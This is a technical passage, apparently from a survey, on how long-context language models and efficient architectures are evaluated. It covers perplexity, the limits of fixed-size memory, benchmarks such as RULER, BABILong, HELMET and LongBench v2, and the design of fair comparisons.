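Ordinary perplexity is more informative when researchers follow a single model through training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, a Transformer, during additional training on long sequences. The model's average perplexity on 64,000-token samples fell steadily but at a slowing rate, which matched the gains in its long-context ability. The architecture stayed the same and the training data changed little, so fewer things could affect the average. Papers on efficient models usually compare different architectures, and average perplexity is least reliable for such comparisons. Later sections describe matched models with equal perplexity but unequal recall.

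### What a sharp rise reveals

Perplexity curves do reveal some long-context failures. Mehta and colleagues also tested a larger hybrid, which combined their state space layers with attention over blocks of 512 tokens. On mathematics papers, its perplexity was 2.51 at 4,000 tokens, 18.27 at 16,000 and 125.2 at 65,000. This increase is enough to show, without a question-answering test, that the model as trained can't use a 65,000-token paper. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) reports similarly sharp increases for a version of Mamba-2 on long sequences.

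The rise is also too large to come only from losing access to distant text. An increase in perplexity from 2.51 to 125.2 adds 3.9 to the average error per token. If only the 1% of tokens that need distant text were affected, the error on each would have to rise by about 390, which would require implausibly small probabilities. The model must also have become worse at predicting ordinary tokens, including those that depend only on the previous sentence. A model that only loses access to distant text produces a nearly flat curve, as the sliding-window models of Xiao and colleagues did. A flat curve therefore rules out a general breakdown, but the model may still be unable to use any distant text.

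For the same reason, a fix that lowers perplexity on long inputs does not necessarily restore the model's ability to use them. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives an example with Llama-2-7B, a full-attention model with a training length of 4,096 tokens, on a long arithmetic task. At 16,384 tokens, the model's perplexity was above 100. Position interpolation, which rescales token positions to fit the range seen in training, reduced it to 15.38, but the model still got few answers exactly right. Its perplexity on the answer tokens alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would have given.

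## What long outputs require of a model

The second step of the inference also relies on fluent output. Whether a model must keep track of all fifty pages to write fifty pages of readable prose depends on the task, but it seems to have done so either way.

A long output can provide evidence about a model's memory only if whether a later part is right depends on something much earlier, either in the input or in the model's own output. Examples are a travel plan with fixed dates, a change that must reach every file in a repository, and a long multiplication. A rambling story needs very little memory because the model can avoid any fact it has lost. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal languages, makes the same distinction for grammars. Applying a grammar's rules at random trivially produces a grammatical sentence, but producing one with a required meaning can be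 as hard as parsing, or harder.

### Why a fixed memory eventually fails

Malach and colleagues proved a limit on constrained output for all models with fixed-size memory. The limit applies to the long-form tasks described earlier, whose exact definition uses a fraction α between 0 and 1. For problems of size n, they count the fewest answers needed to include a correct one for at least a fraction α of the problems. If that count grows without limit as n grows, the task is a long-form generation task with coverage α.

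The theorem states that, on any such task, every fixed-memory model has some problem size beyond which it gets at least a fraction 1 − α of the problems wrong. The proof counts the possible answers:

1. A fixed-size memory has a finite number of possible states, S.
2. When the model starts its answer, its memory is in one of those states. After that, it receives nothing except its own output. If it always picks its most likely token, the same starting state always leads to the same answer.
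3. The model can therefore give at most S different answers.
4. On large enough problems, any S answers cover less than a fraction α of the cases, so the model is right less often than that.

Sampling tokens at random doesn't help, because for each starting state some answer is the most likely to be correct, and a random choice can't beat always giving that answer.

Suppose a model with 10 bits of memory, and therefore 1,024 possible states, has to add two four-digit numbers. There are 17,999 possible sums, but the model can give at most 1,024 different answers. Even if those were the most common sums, it would be right on only about 11% of problems. With six-digit numbers, it would be right on about 0.1%.

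Written reasoning doesn't remove the limit. A Transformer can look up its earlier reasoning in its KV cache, but a fixed-memory model has to compress that reasoning into its state, so even after a million tokens it starts its answer from one of S possible states. A single tool call doesn't help either, because the model must also store the result in its state before it begins the answer.

The theorem proves that a limit exists, but real models usually fail long before they reach it. The 64 MiB state in the earlier example could in principle hold a number of about 160 million digits, so if such a model fails at twenty digits, the likely cause is what it learned in training. The theorem also assumes that each problem has one correct answer. A story has no single correct continuation, so a model that writes endless stories doesn't contradict the theorem.

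### What an external memory changes

The second step of the proof fails if new information can reach the model while it is answering. Malach and colleagues therefore also studied models that can call a tool any number of times. Their theoretical tool is a row of cells with a pointer, and the model can read the current cell, write to it, or move the pointer left or right.

This is the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules that specify, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A model that imitates one only has to hold the table and the current state, however long the tape is. If its training examples have shown it nearly all the rules, a larger problem only requires more steps of the same kind. Malach and colleagues used this to prove that, for any long-form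 task a computer can carry out, there are training examples from which a fixed-memory model can learn to keep its error low at every larger problem size.

The guarantee requires training examples that spell out a correct algorithm, so someone must already know one. The proof also assumes a simple rule-matching learner instead of gradient descent, the method used to train real networks.

Malach and colleagues trained small models to follow textbook procedures using pointers that move through the text and read one token at a time. Mamba and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, learned addition from numbers of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. For the other tasks, the table shows the largest size at which each model scored above 5% and its accuracy at that size. The logic task used a text-search tool instead of pointers.

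| Task and largest training size | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (full attention) | Mistral-style (sliding window) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by one digit, 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) | 13 (25%) |
| Multiplying by two digits, 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) | 20 (33%) |
| Evaluating a logic graph, 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) | 500 (9%) |
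| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

These results are the best of several runs, and Mamba's results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle varied widely between runs. That puzzle is the most demanding test, since the solution for 12 disks takes more than 385,000 tokens and a single wrong token counts as failure.

Pythia keeps every token, so its failures come from exceeding its training length rather than from a lack of memory. The Mistral-style model has a fixed-size memory, like Mamba, and had the same tools, but it extrapolated poorly too. So besides having a fixed-size memory and a tool, the network must learn a procedure that carries over to longer problems.

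Mamba was worse at adding long numbers without the interactive tool. Versions that wrote the sum directly were perfect on five-digit numbers but generalized little or not at all to longer ones. The same was true of a version that called a calculator once, even though the calculator did all the arithmetic and the model only had to copy the numbers. A version that had to predict the tool's replies itself did poorly even on five digits.

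A more realistic test used synthetic Python repositories with each function in its own file. The model had to pass a missing variable from the main program through each intermediate function to the one that needed it. Malach and colleagues fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia on repositories of up to 16 functions. When the training examples came from a language-model coding agent, Pythia was better on small repositories and fixed over 90% of them. Mamba stayed more accurate on larger repositories if it had learned to fix a few files, run the program and repeat. Mamba failed on large repositories when it had learned to print every file and then write all the changes at once.

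Repairing a large repository this way shows that a fixed-memory agent can work out what to look up next, but not that it retained the repository, which was stored on disk. The compute per token stays constant, but every lookup adds tokens.

### How benchmarks score long outputs

The quality of a long output is harder to measure than its length. LongWriter (Bai et al., 2024) asks for open-ended pieces, such as a 30,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire. LongProc (Ye, Yin et al., 2025) argues that grading such text is inherently subjective.

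Two unrelated benchmarks from September and October 2024 are both called LongGenBench, and both specify in advance what a correct output must contain. *LONGGENBENCH* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, October 2024) joins 30 to 80 existing test questions into one prompt and requires a single response that answers them in order. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 75.6%, and Gemini-1.5-Flash's only from 86.2% to 85.0%. Accuracy declined towards the end of the response, but the questions were sorted by length, so the later ones were also longer. The questions are independent, so a model can answer the thirtieth without remembering its first 29 answers.

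In the September benchmark, *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), a model must write a year of diary entries or menus, or describe a skyscraper floor by floor or a city block by block. Each output should be about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long. The prompt specifies some details, such as a law firm on floor 54, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a garden on every tenth floor starting at floor 20. The overall score is the share of entries the model completed multiplied by the share of these instructions it followed.

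GPT-4o-mini had the highest score at 16,000 tokens, 32.4%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.6% at that length and 16.0% at 32,000. Models followed instructions less reliably as outputs grew past about 4,000 tokens. The only purely recurrent model, Mamba-2.8B, scored 0.2% and 0.1% at those two lengths. Its scores are weak evidence about recurrent memory because its stated context length was only 2,000 tokens and it completed 11% of the entries in the shorter test.

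The LongWriter project trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to write at length, which made its output longer without making it follow the prompt. In the shorter test, this version's successful responses averaged 11,036 words, compared with 8,804 for Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall score was 6.5%, against 20.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In LongProc, each line of the output depends on the input and on the lines before it. In one of its six tasks, the model is given a list of connections between cities, with exactly one onward connection from each, and must write out the complete route between two of them. In another, people and objects move between rooms, and the model must record at every step where one person believes an object to be. The instructions describe the procedure, so the difficulty is in carrying it out over a long output. The table gives average scores at three maximum output lengths.

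| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 19.0 | 9.0 | 1.1 |

Jamba-1.5-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid with recurrent Mamba layers, did badly. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, also did badly, so Jamba's result doesn't show that the recurrent layers were the cause. All five models date from 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

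Some of the decline with length comes from the scoring, because the route and belief tasks count an answer as correct only if every step is correct. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 20 steps without error 82% of the time, but 200 steps only 13% of the time, even if its memory never got worse. Ye and colleagues therefore also divided the correct output into four parts and tested the models on each part separately, giving them the correct text of all the earlier parts. Accuracy on both tasks still fell in the later parts. The models' own earlier mistakes can't explain that, so producing a correct step must have become harder as the text grew.

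### Long inputs without long outputs

A model can also be good with long inputs and bad at long outputs. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 1,400 papers in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* and concluded that models were remarkably good at understanding complex contexts but much weaker at generating equally sophisticated long outputs. Wu and colleagues compared models' scores on their long-output benchmark with their scores on RULER, the suite of long-input tests, and found a correlation of 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000. Their comparison chart includes only five models, so these figures are rough, but they fit the view that the two abilities overlap only partly.

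A poor long output is weak evidence that a model can't use a long input, because some of the weakness in long outputs has little to do with memory. GPT-4o completed only 67% of the entries in the shorter test, partly because it tended to write a few examples instead of the full set. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data contributes to the weakness, since most examples that teach models to follow instructions are under 200 tokens long. They also found significant repetition in about 45% of long outputs.

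### Spending cheap tokens on reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. Reducing the compute needed per token can directly improve their answers, because the same compute then allows longer working or more attempts at the problem.

*M1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter hybrid, made by converting a Llama model and training it on mathematics. Only six of the hybrid's 28 layers use full attention. With large batches, it generated text about three times as fast as a Transformer of the same size. The paper compared its accuracy with that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Transformer half its size. On single attempts at problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the hybrid scored 22.0% and the smaller Transformer 23.5%. On the 2024 problems, the hybrid scored 23.0% and the smaller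 Transformer 28.9%.

M1's advantage appeared when Wang and colleagues compared the models at equal generation time. At peak speed, M1 produced 15,169 tokens per second and the Transformer 7,263, so 32 attempts of 8,000 tokens each would take about 17 seconds with M1 and 35 with the Transformer. For the same generation time, M1 was more accurate at four of the five maximum attempt lengths tested. Wang and colleagues estimated generation times from peak speed instead of timing each answer. Raising the maximum sequence length during reinforcement learning from 4,096 to about 24,000 tokens increased M1's accuracy on the 2025 problems from under 7.5% to 22.5%.

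In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 512 attempts per problem, stopped those in which the model's confidence dropped, and took a vote among the rest.

| Model | Type | 2025 AIME score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | Hybrid | 96.7% | 95 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Transformer | 82.8% | 175 million |
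| Nemotron-H-8B | Hybrid | 43.3% | 167 million |

The two hybrids' scores differ by 53 points, so the architecture can't be the main reason for Falcon's high score. Chaabane and colleagues attribute most of Falcon's reasoning gains to fine-tuning on carefully selected worked solutions.

These results show that hybrids can reason well over long stretches of their own text. They are much weaker evidence about long inputs, because a competition problem is only a few sentences long and the model can restate any part of it as needed. Each attempt in a vote is also a separate sequence, so making 512 attempts doesn't require the model to remember more than a single attempt does. As with any hybrid, the full-attention layers may have been the ones that retrieved earlier text. A later section covers reasoning about long documents.

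Extra reasoning also stops helping at some point, however little compute it takes. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a "sweet spot" beyond which forcing a model to continue can destabilize it. Sound reasoning tends to be shorter, because models often write at length when trying to recover from a mistake.

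## How the use of long inputs is tested

Fast, fluent generation doesn't show that a model retains information from its whole input or that it can use what it retains, so researchers give models long inputs and ask questions that depend on them. In some tests the model has to find one out-of-place sentence in a collection of essays, and in others it has to identify the murderer in a detective novel. Developers usually report both kinds of result as a percentage at a given number of tokens.

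### Long Range Arena

The first common benchmark for efficient models came from Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*. Until then, nearly every paper on an efficient Transformer had used its own choice of tasks. Tay and colleagues set six, with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 elements, and made the inputs long by feeding in text one character at a time and pictures one pixel at a time. Models had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether one research paper cited another, what a small picture showed, and whether a dashed path joined two dots (in two sizes of picture). The sixth task was nested arithmetic, such as

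MAX(4, 3, MIN(2, 3), 1, 0, MEDIAN(1, 5, 8, 9, 2))

where the answer is 5. Every model started from random weights and trained only on the task, because the researchers wanted to compare architectures without the influence of pretraining.

On the five Long Range Arena tasks that at least one model could learn, the ordinary Transformer averaged 54.4% and the best efficient variant 55.0%. In 2022, S4, a state space model and forerunner of Mamba, raised the best average on all six tasks from 59.4% to 86.1%. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* that the new architectures didn't repeat the Transformer's success in real-world use.

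Part of the reason was the training. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained models to predict hidden parts of each task's own training inputs, and only then trained them on the answers. This raised a Transformer's average from 74.3% to 86.2%, level with S4, without new data. Language models are always pretrained in this way, so comparisons that skipped this step were weak evidence about them.

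Some of the tasks also needed less long-range information than their lengths suggested. Miralles-González and colleagues trained networks in which each position could combine information only from its near neighbors. On film reviews, a network with a reach of 12 characters in each direction scored 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for MEGA, then the best model on the benchmark. A review contains many short phrases like "a waste of time", and a model can presumably add them up without relating one part of the review to another. The citation task gave a similar result. The criticism applies less to the other tasks. On the smaller path task, networks with a short reach scored close to chance, and even a reach of 180 pixels gave only 72%, compared with 96% for MEGA.

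Tay and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring how far back a trained Transformer attended, and found large distances. But that result describes only the model they measured, and they noted that a better model might need a shorter span. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, later raised attention's scores on the benchmark by biasing it toward nearby, smoothly varying information, which also suggests that the benchmark favors models that rely on nearby information.

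The rankings also depended on which tasks were included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recomputed them for different subsets. Without the arithmetic task, the Sparse Transformer rose from eighth of eleven models to first, although the top three then differed by only a few hundredths of a point.

### Finding one sentence

To test language models directly, researchers used recall tasks. In a passkey test, the model has to find a number hidden in thousands of repetitions of filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A needle test hides a sentence, called the needle, in real essays. A typical needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the model has to give that number in answer to a question at the end.

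A pass shows that the model can return one short, odd statement from that distance. This result is particularly weak for a model with a fixed-size memory, because a magic number in the middle of an essay about start-ups is easy to recognize as worth storing and takes up almost no space. The model could pass at ten million tokens and have kept nothing else. As with any recall test, a failure is more informative than a pass.

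Needle tests also no longer distinguish between models. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, note that Meta lengthened Llama 3.1's training sequences in six stages, moving to the next only once the model solved the needle test. Passing a test is not independent evidence of a model's ability if the developer trained the model until it passed.

### RULER and effective context length

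*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes harder versions of the needle test and other kinds of task. A program generates all 13 tasks, so researchers can make the inputs as long as they like. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), the report on a family of hybrid models, groups these tasks by type.

| Type | Tasks | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 8 | The text gives magic numbers for "long-context" and "large-model". What is the one for "long-context"? | 12345 |
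| Variable tracking | 1 | X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 appear far apart. Which variables equal 12345? | X1, X2, X3 |
| Aggregation | 2 | Which words occur most often in this long list? | The most frequent words |
| Question answering | 2 | One paragraph among many unrelated ones contains the answer to a question. | The fact in that paragraph |

Hsieh and colleagues also measured each model's effective context length. They tested the models at 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task and length, and averaged the scores on the 13 tasks at each length. A model's effective length is the longest one at which its average exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama-2-7B at its full training length of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4, which accepted 128,000 tokens, had an effective length of 64,000.

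The rule is useful, but a single average can hide weak results on some tasks. A model can average above 85.6% with perfect scores on the eight needle tasks and only 63% on the other five. It could even pass with a zero on variable tracking if it did well enough on the other tasks.

The threshold also mixes general ability with tolerance of length. LWM-7B, which accepts a million tokens, scored 82.3% at 4,000 tokens and 65.0% at 128,000, while Mistral-7B fell from 93.6% to 13.8% over the same range. Mistral has an effective length of 16,000 tokens. LWM has none because it was already below the threshold on short inputs, even though it lost far less as the input grew. Comparing architectures therefore requires their scores across the full range of input lengths.

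The number also depends heavily on the task. GPT-4 reached 64,000 tokens on RULER. On BABILong, with a similar threshold of 85%, it reached about 16,000 tokens for questions that need one fact, but for questions that need two, it passed only when there was no background text.

### Facts that must be combined

BABILong takes short invented stories about people and objects and scatters their sentences, in order, through the text of real books. One story contains "Mary got the milk there" and, later, "Mary travelled to the hallway." The question is "Where is the milk?" and the answer is the hallway. The model has to find both sentences and combine them in the right order.

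Simple search isn't enough to answer such a question. Kuratov and colleagues tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate program picks out passages that resemble the question and gives only those to the model. It could find the sentence about the milk but could miss the one about the hallway, which doesn't mention milk. Sparse-attention models have a related problem when they select what to read, although they can select again at every layer.

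BABILong also includes a run with no background text, in which the median model correctly answered 99% of the one-fact questions, 64% of the two-fact questions and 38% of the three-fact questions. A low score on three-fact questions at 100,000 tokens may therefore not be due to length.

Kuratov and colleagues trained a small Mamba, with 130 million parameters, on the task itself, and it had the best overall results among the fine-tuned models they compared. Small Transformers with an added recurrent memory, trained on up to 16,000 tokens, kept working at ten million tokens and beyond. So a small fixed-size memory can carry facts across a very long text. But these models had learned in training what sort of sentence would matter. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the facts are short and similar, which helps a model tell them from the surrounding book. Learning to keep sentences like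 "Mary travelled to the hallway" and discard the novel around them doesn't show that a model could answer a question about the novel.

Two newer tests make the background harder to discard. In one, MRCR, the input is a long conversation in which the user makes near-identical requests several times. For example, the user might ask for a poem about tapirs four times, among requests for poems about other animals and stories about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce the third tapir poem. No single sentence stands out, and the model must track order as well as content.

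GraphWalks fills the input with a list of connections between nodes. If the list is A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, a question might be which nodes lead directly to D (B and C) or which are two steps from A (D). The lines all look alike, and the model can't identify the ones it will need before the question is given. Questions about several steps also require a chain of lookups, each depending on the previous one.

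### Realistic tasks

The tests so far use artificial questions, so their value depends on whether they predict performance on real work. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) checked this in *HELMET* with 35 models at 128,000 tokens. HELMET has seven types of task: synthetic recall, answering questions from retrieved passages, answering with citations, ranking passages by relevance, learning a task from many examples, answering questions about long documents, and summarization. In one learning task, the prompt contains many questions, each labeled with a category number, and the model has to give the number for a new question. The numbers replace labels such as "location", so the model must learn the categories from the examples.

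Yen and colleagues ranked the models on each synthetic and each realistic task, then calculated the correlations between the rankings, where 1 means identical order. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. For any single realistic category, the correlation was at most 0.8 for the original needle test and below 0.85 for the RULER average.

Those figures might look respectable, but most models scored either close to zero or close to 100% on the needle test. Much of the correlation probably comes from separating models that break down at 128,000 tokens from those that don't. It can't help anyone choose between two models that both pass. Here are three that did:

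| Score at 128,000 tokens | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Jamba-1.5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 70.2 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| Ranking passages | 50.0 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Answers with citations | 44.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Learning from many examples | 86.3 | 83.9 | 91.0 |

Jamba, the only hybrid, scored best of the three on learning from examples but was far behind GPT-4o on citations, a difference that an average across tasks would hide. Scores on harder recall tasks, in which other needles surround the right one, predicted performance on realistic tasks better than scores on the plain needle test did. Scores on questions about retrieved passages predicted it even better, probably because all the passages are relevant to the question but only one or two contain the answer.

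Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) made more use of real documents in *LongBench v2*. They paid 97 people with university backgrounds to write four-choice questions about texts they had read or used themselves. The benchmark has 503 questions, on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. In one type of question, the model has to identify the killer in a detective novel. In another, it has to translate using a vocabulary book for a language it is unlikely to have learned.

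The question writers had to revise any question that three fast language models all answered correctly, or that a human reviewer answered correctly within three minutes. Reviewers with search tools and a 15-minute limit scored 53.7%, and the best model in 2024, o1-preview, scored 57.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. With 503 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 4 points either way, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

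A good score on LongBench v2 is better evidence of understanding than a good RULER score, but it is poor evidence about any particular length. Almost four in five questions come with texts of fewer than 128,000 words. When a text exceeds a model's limit, testers normally truncate it, as *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) does under the benchmark's own protocol. The model still gets a score on that question and may guess right.

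Lower scores on the long questions than on the short ones are not necessarily caused by length, because the subject changes too. The median code question has 167,000 words of context, while the median question about a past conversation has 25,000. *LooGLE v2* (2025), another benchmark of long real-world texts, warns of the same problem in its own tasks.

### Where current models stand

The most recent broad comparison is by Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), who ran older tests on 30 models in addition to introducing *LEAPS*, a benchmark of state tracking and pattern learning that a later section covers. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all scored near the maximum on recall, but their scores still differed on GraphWalks, MRCR and LongBench v2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

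These results don't support any firm conclusion about efficient architectures, because the three companies mostly don't disclose how their models handle attention. A high score at 512,000 tokens could come from full attention, sparse attention or a hybrid.

The table gives scores for open-weight models at 128,000 tokens. The recall column averages one task from HELMET and three from RULER, all with distractors or several values to find.

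| Model | Recall | GraphWalks | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.1 | 42.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 98.5 | 14.0 | 26.7 |
| Kimi Linear | 98.4 | 55.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.8 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 52.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |

The first three models score within a point of each other on recall but are more than 40 points apart on GraphWalks. Kimi Linear, a hybrid, has the best MRCR score in the comparison at this length. So a hybrid can do well on a demanding recall test, though its attention layers may have retrieved the information.

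Some of the scores are suspicious. Qwen3.5-35B also scored zero on MRCR at 8,000 tokens, where its recall was 98.2%. This is unlikely to be a failure of memory, and the output format or the limit on output length is a more likely cause. On GraphWalks, four older Qwen3 models all scored exactly 29.0 at 128,000 tokens, which was more than they could process and where their recall was zero. An empty or useless answer apparently scores 29 at that length, perhaps because the correct answer to some questions is that no node qualifies. If so, Nemotron's 27.8 is no better than the score for a useless answer, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct's 14.0 is worse.

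### How a score can mislead

The GraphWalks figures illustrate the general problem that a model can earn points without using the input. It may already know the answer. RULER's question-answering tasks reuse public datasets of short passages, and as Hsieh and colleagues added more distracting paragraphs, Yi-34B's accuracy approached its score with no paragraphs. Some of its answers at long lengths matched the ones it gave without the documents. The long-input score alone would therefore have overstated how much the model used the documents. Some of HELMET's tasks reduce this risk by changing the names of characters in novels.

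Conspicuous needles inflate scores in a different way, since the model does use the input but the task is unrealistically easy. Hsieh and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the essays with other needles while keeping the length at 256,000 tokens. Yi-34B's score fell by about 40 points. It often returned a value from near the right place, as if it had found the region but not the exact line.

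Scores also depend on where the relevant information is in the input. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) describes tests that moved several relevant pieces of text through the input together, and then moved them apart. Larger and commercial models performed fairly well when the pieces moved together. Separating the pieces was a more serious problem. On retrieval tasks, scores fell sharply as soon as the pieces were separated, and then more slowly as the distance grew. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2025), You, Tang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Mamba, which did well when the key information was in one place and worse when it was spread out. A benchmark in which each answer depends on a single passage would not detect this weakness. RULER's developers also acknowledge that it does not report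 scores by position.

Contamination means that the test, or something very like it, was in the training data. Generated tests such as BABILong protect against memorized answers, because a tester can produce new items at any time. But models can still be trained on the format, since anyone can use a public generator to make training data. Bai and colleagues found that 67 of 70 sampled LongBench v2 questions could not be answered with 15 minutes of web searching. They checked this before the benchmark was public, and the benchmark's questions and answers have now been online for about two years.

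The scoring method can also give misleading results. Many summarization benchmarks use ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a reference summary. On summaries of novels at 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o had a ROUGE score of 17.0 and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B had 16.4. *HELMET* instead scored the summaries on factual accuracy and fluency, which gave GPT-4o 32.9 and Llama-3.2-1B 3.1. Scoring can also understate a model's ability. The Jamba developers could not reproduce Gemini's high RULER scores and found that Gemini often refused to answer. A refusal counts as a failure of recall even if the model could have recalled the fact.

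The input length in a headline claim often comes from the easiest test. The BABILong paper reports that a recurrent memory model processed 50 million tokens, a record at the time, but the questions needed only one fact each and the model had been trained on that kind of question.

### A fair comparison

Comparing two published models would be nearly useless to a company that wants to know whether an efficient model could replace a full-attention model for questions about contracts. Hsieh and colleagues found that Mamba fell far behind Llama-2-7B on RULER, but their Mamba had 2.8 billion parameters, less than half as many as the Llama model, and the two had different training data. The gap could come from the architecture, the size or the training data.

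The two models should therefore have the same number of parameters, the same training data and the same training sequence length, to rule out the most obvious alternative explanations for a difference in scores. Both models also need the usual pretraining, and each needs settings that suit it, because Long Range Arena showed that a training recipe can be the same for both models and still be one that nobody would use.

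In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) come close to this for hybrids. They converted one Transformer into several hybrids with the same data, settings and share of attention layers, changing only the type of the other layers. On long-context benchmarks, hybrids with state space layers scored at least 5.5% higher in relative terms than those with sliding windows, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory.

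Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found the opposite for most of their converted models, in which the sliding window usually won. The two results are compatible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept full attention in some layers and trained their 8-billion-parameter hybrids on up to 150 billion tokens, while Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues trained some of their converted models on only 20 million. A recurrent layer may need both that much training and some full-attention layers alongside it to be more useful than a sliding window.

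Once the models are matched, the testers should vary the input length, starting with only the relevant clauses. If a model can't work out the penalty from three clauses on one page, its failure on 240 pages isn't evidence about its memory. Length can explain only the drop in performance from that starting point.

Testers should also move the evidence at each length, both as a block and piece by piece. A model that finds every fact in the second half of a document and none in the first has the same average score as one that finds half the facts throughout, but it would miss a definition on page 3. A sharp cutoff at a fixed distance from the end suggests that the model can only use a fixed window of text, while a gradual decline suggests that its state loses older information over time. This testing takes many questions. Six lengths and six positions make 36 combinations, and even with 100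 questions for each, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

The background should contain similar-looking distractors, such as other contracts with their own delivery dates and penalties, so that a model can't succeed by storing only the one sentence that looks unusual. Varying the number of distractors while keeping the length fixed helps show why a model fails. If accuracy falls as distractors are added, the problem is competition between similar facts rather than distance, and a model with a fixed-size memory is especially prone to this. The question should come after the documents, because a recurrent model that receives the question first can store only what it needs to answer it.

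Another run should leave the documents out. Any score the models get without them comes from prior knowledge, lucky guesses or quirks of the scoring, so only the improvement over that score can count as use of the input. A stricter test keeps the documents but edits one clause, such as the amendment on page 180, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

Speed should be reported in the same table as accuracy and measured on the same inputs, with the same hardware and limit on output length. It should include the time to process the documents as well as the time per generated token, because a model giving a one-line answer about a long contract processes far more text than it generates. Using the same inputs prevents a claim from combining a speedup at a million tokens with accuracy at 100,000. The comparison also shows when a model is faster per token but needs so many more reasoning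 tokens that its answer arrives no sooner.

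## How much a fixed-size memory can hold

The third step of the inference is that the model retains information from the whole sequence. Full attention does this by design, because the KV cache has an entry for every token, but a recurrent model can retain only as much as its state can hold. Counting the bits in the state gives a loose upper limit on that amount, and analyzing how a matrix memory stores facts gives a much lower one.

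### Counting bits

Suppose a model reads n random tokens and then has to repeat them. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^n possible texts. A state of B bits can take 2^B different values, and by the counting argument given earlier for long outputs, the model can give at most one answer for each value. To copy every possible text, it therefore needs a separate state for each:

2^B ≥ V^n, which means B ≥ n log₂ V

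*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model with a fixed memory of B bits can copy at most a fraction 2^B / V^n of the texts that are n tokens long, where V is the vocabulary size. Copying all of them takes at least n log2 V bits. Each bit short of that halves the maximum fraction, so a model whose memory is ten bits too small can copy at most one text in 1,024.

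The 32-layer recurrent model in the earlier memory calculation has a state of 64 MiB, or about 537 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits, so the state can hold at most about 31.6 million random tokens. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so it needs fewer bits per token. The 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer of Arora and colleagues reached a perplexity of 7.26, and a model with that perplexity could in principle encode text at log₂ 7.26 ≈ 2.9 bits per token. At that rate, almost 190 million tokens would fit.

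Recurrent models often fail to recall facts from a few thousand tokens. A shortage of raw bits can't be the reason.

### Interference between facts

A matrix memory can't use its bits that efficiently, because it adds every fact into the same table, and facts interfere when their keys overlap. Only perpendicular keys avoid overlap, and if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be perpendicular to one another. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) pointed out this limit for linear attention.

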